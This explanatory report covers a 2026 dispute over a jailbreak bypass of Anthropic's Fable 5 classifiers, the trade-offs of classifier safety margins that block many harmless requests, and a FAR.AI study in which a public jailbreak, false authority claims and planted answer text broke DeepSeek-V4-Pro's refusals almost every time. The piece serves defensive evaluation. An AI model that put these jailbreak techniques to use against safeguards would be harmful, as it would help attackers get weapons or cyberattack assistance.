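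On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence for particular exports. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone.

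In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He also warns that controls on a model can lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix it.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also said the bypass made it possible to operate a cyber weapon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials say Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

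Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its 12 June statement, it said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic also said that other models it tested, including GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had matched Fable 5's results. It said that even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the code that demonstrated an attack.

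If those tests were fair, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the researchers might have found harder ones by using the same bypass on different software. A more useful test would apply the bypass to flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't. Sacks would be largely right about the danger if Fable 5 also found those flaws, and Anthropic would be largely right if the classifiers intervened.

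An outside expert partly agreed with each side. Anthropic chose Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a former government adviser, to review Amazon's report. According to Fortune (2026), she found the bypass easy to use but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers.

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier to settle the dispute. The classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

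The new classifier may not have been the only reason the restrictions were lifted. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cites his department's assessment of the risk "now presented" by the models. DW reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. If Anthropic can still train a classifier as fast as it did in 2025, negotiation and testing probably took up most of the 18 days.

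In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, whether Jassy's call had prompted the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said CAISI, part of his department, carries out such assessments. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought even the old safeguards were very strong. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI may have tested the old safeguards after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

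Under the rule above, the right response depends on whose account is correct. If the bypass gave attackers nothing new, Anthropic had plenty of time to train the classifier while people kept using the model. If it gave the public the abilities of Mythos 5, withdrawing the model was probably the only response that was fast and broad enough. Withdrawal would have achieved little if, as Anthropic claims, attackers could switch to GPT‑5.5.

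### The safety margin and its false alarms

Anthropic's main argument that the bypass was minor depends on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones each day. With a narrow margin, its classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 10,000 of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones. The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests a day but also blocks 40,000 more harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if each harmful request could contribute to a disaster, but not if the worst result is mildly offensive text.

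Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as breaking into a system with permission. They should allow clearly harmless work, such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, including finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow this work but blocks much of it as part of its safety margin.

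The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can do. In Anthropic's view, minor jailbreaks such as Amazon's reach only requests inside the margin and can't unlock, for example, help with ransomware. But a wide margin gives people more harmless things to unlock. To outsiders, a bypass that reaches only the margin can look much like one that goes further, and the developer has to persuade them which it was.

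Anthropic set its widest safety margin in biology. According to its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests showed the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. As a result, people with questions about their lab results or homework got answers from a weaker model. Anthropic says that delaying the release instead would have kept everyone from using the model for weeks or months longer.

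On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. The company rewrote the rules for what to block, described harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model, so professional biologists can't yet rely on Fable 5 for research. Anthropic has also introduced a programme that gives verified life scientists less restricted access to some of its models.

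Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous requests. That is less informative than the 85% figure because it doesn't show how many more harmful requests now get through. Nine days before the change, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Its biology result applies to the older, wider classifier, so someone would have to repeat the test to know whether it still holds.

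### Why old attacks need rerunning

A new model may bring back a weakness that people already know how to exploit. In *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI study, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, in May 2026. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

The researchers then tried three kinds of jailbreak. Someone had written the first for an earlier model, DeepSeek‑V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked unchanged on V4‑Pro for every request. The researchers developed the other two, which each succeeded 99.6% of the time across all subjects.

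| Jailbreak | Success rate | Attacker's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public jailbreak for the earlier model | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Text planted at the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so these answers were probably not degraded like many of those Anthropic's red-teamers got.

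DeepSeek could have found the first problem before release by spending about 15 minutes testing a jailbreak that was already public. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes to the model's safeguards had not fixed it. They can't tell whether DeepSeek never tried the old jailbreak or tried it and released the model anyway. A company that tested only direct requests would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect a problem.

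Old attacks can start working again for several reasons. A new model may not learn everything its predecessor learned about refusing. A more capable model may understand a disguised request that confused the old one. A classifier trained on the old model's answers may do worse on answers in a different style. The developer therefore needs to rerun its collection of attacks whenever it changes the model, a classifier or the tools the model can use, including when it loosens a safeguard to reduce false alarms.

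In 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers against jailbreaks that had worked during its bounty programme. Its previous classifiers blocked 93.1% of them, and the ones it was preparing to release blocked 98.3%. Software can run such tests without taking much of the red team's time.

Developers need to try each attack enough times to detect a low success rate. But a single success in 60 attempts doesn't prove that the defence has got worse, because an attack that has always worked 0.5% of the time would succeed at least once in about a quarter of such tests. After a single success, developers should run more attempts before deciding whether to delay the release.

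Rerunning old attacks matters even more for a model like V4‑Pro because a developer can't repair or recall weights that other people have downloaded. DeepSeek could add a classifier to its own service, but it can't make anyone else use one. Of the five responses, only delaying the release can protect every copy, and only if the developer finds the problem first.

### Whether patching distracts from unknown attacks

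Working on reported attacks leaves staff less time to look for others. Progress on reported attacks is also easier to measure. An engineer who blocks one can show that its success rate fell from 60% to 1%, while a red-teamer who spends the same week exploring may have nothing to show. A company that rewards measurable progress could therefore end up well defended against known attacks but less prepared for new ones.

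Some evidence supports this concern. Peng and colleagues' best defence was much weaker against altered attacks than against similar ones, even though they had altered only techniques that the defence had already been exposed to. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers usually develop new attacks once a defence starts working. In its 2025 report, Anthropic also expected that some future attacks would get around rapid response entirely and require a different kind of protection.

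A developer with several layers of defence doesn't have to anticipate every attack. An output classifier looks for dangerous information in the answer, so it may catch an attack even if the way of asking is new. Monitoring can catch others later. In Fable 5's launch week, for example, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have got past its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had only talked the model out of its refusals, and that separate classifiers still protected against the most dangerous uses. This was Anthropic's own judgement, but the distinction is sound, because persuading a model to answer doesn't turn off a classifier that checks the answer.

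Layers help much less if they share a weakness. Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of new attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of new attacks get through all three. But if 5% of new attacks use a disguise that none of the layers can detect, at least 5% get through, 50 times as many. So it helps to add a layer that works differently. Anthropic has considered classifiers that examine the model's internal activity instead of its text, which might detect a dangerous subject even when the wording hides it.

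Patching can also help against attacks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic says that training against one category of jailbreak can defend well against entirely different ones. A developer can check this by leaving one known class of attack out of a classifier's training and then testing the classifier against it. If the classifier blocks most of those attacks, patching probably generalises. If it doesn't, the developer should put less effort into collecting more examples and more into searching for new kinds of attack and adding a different kind of defensive layer.
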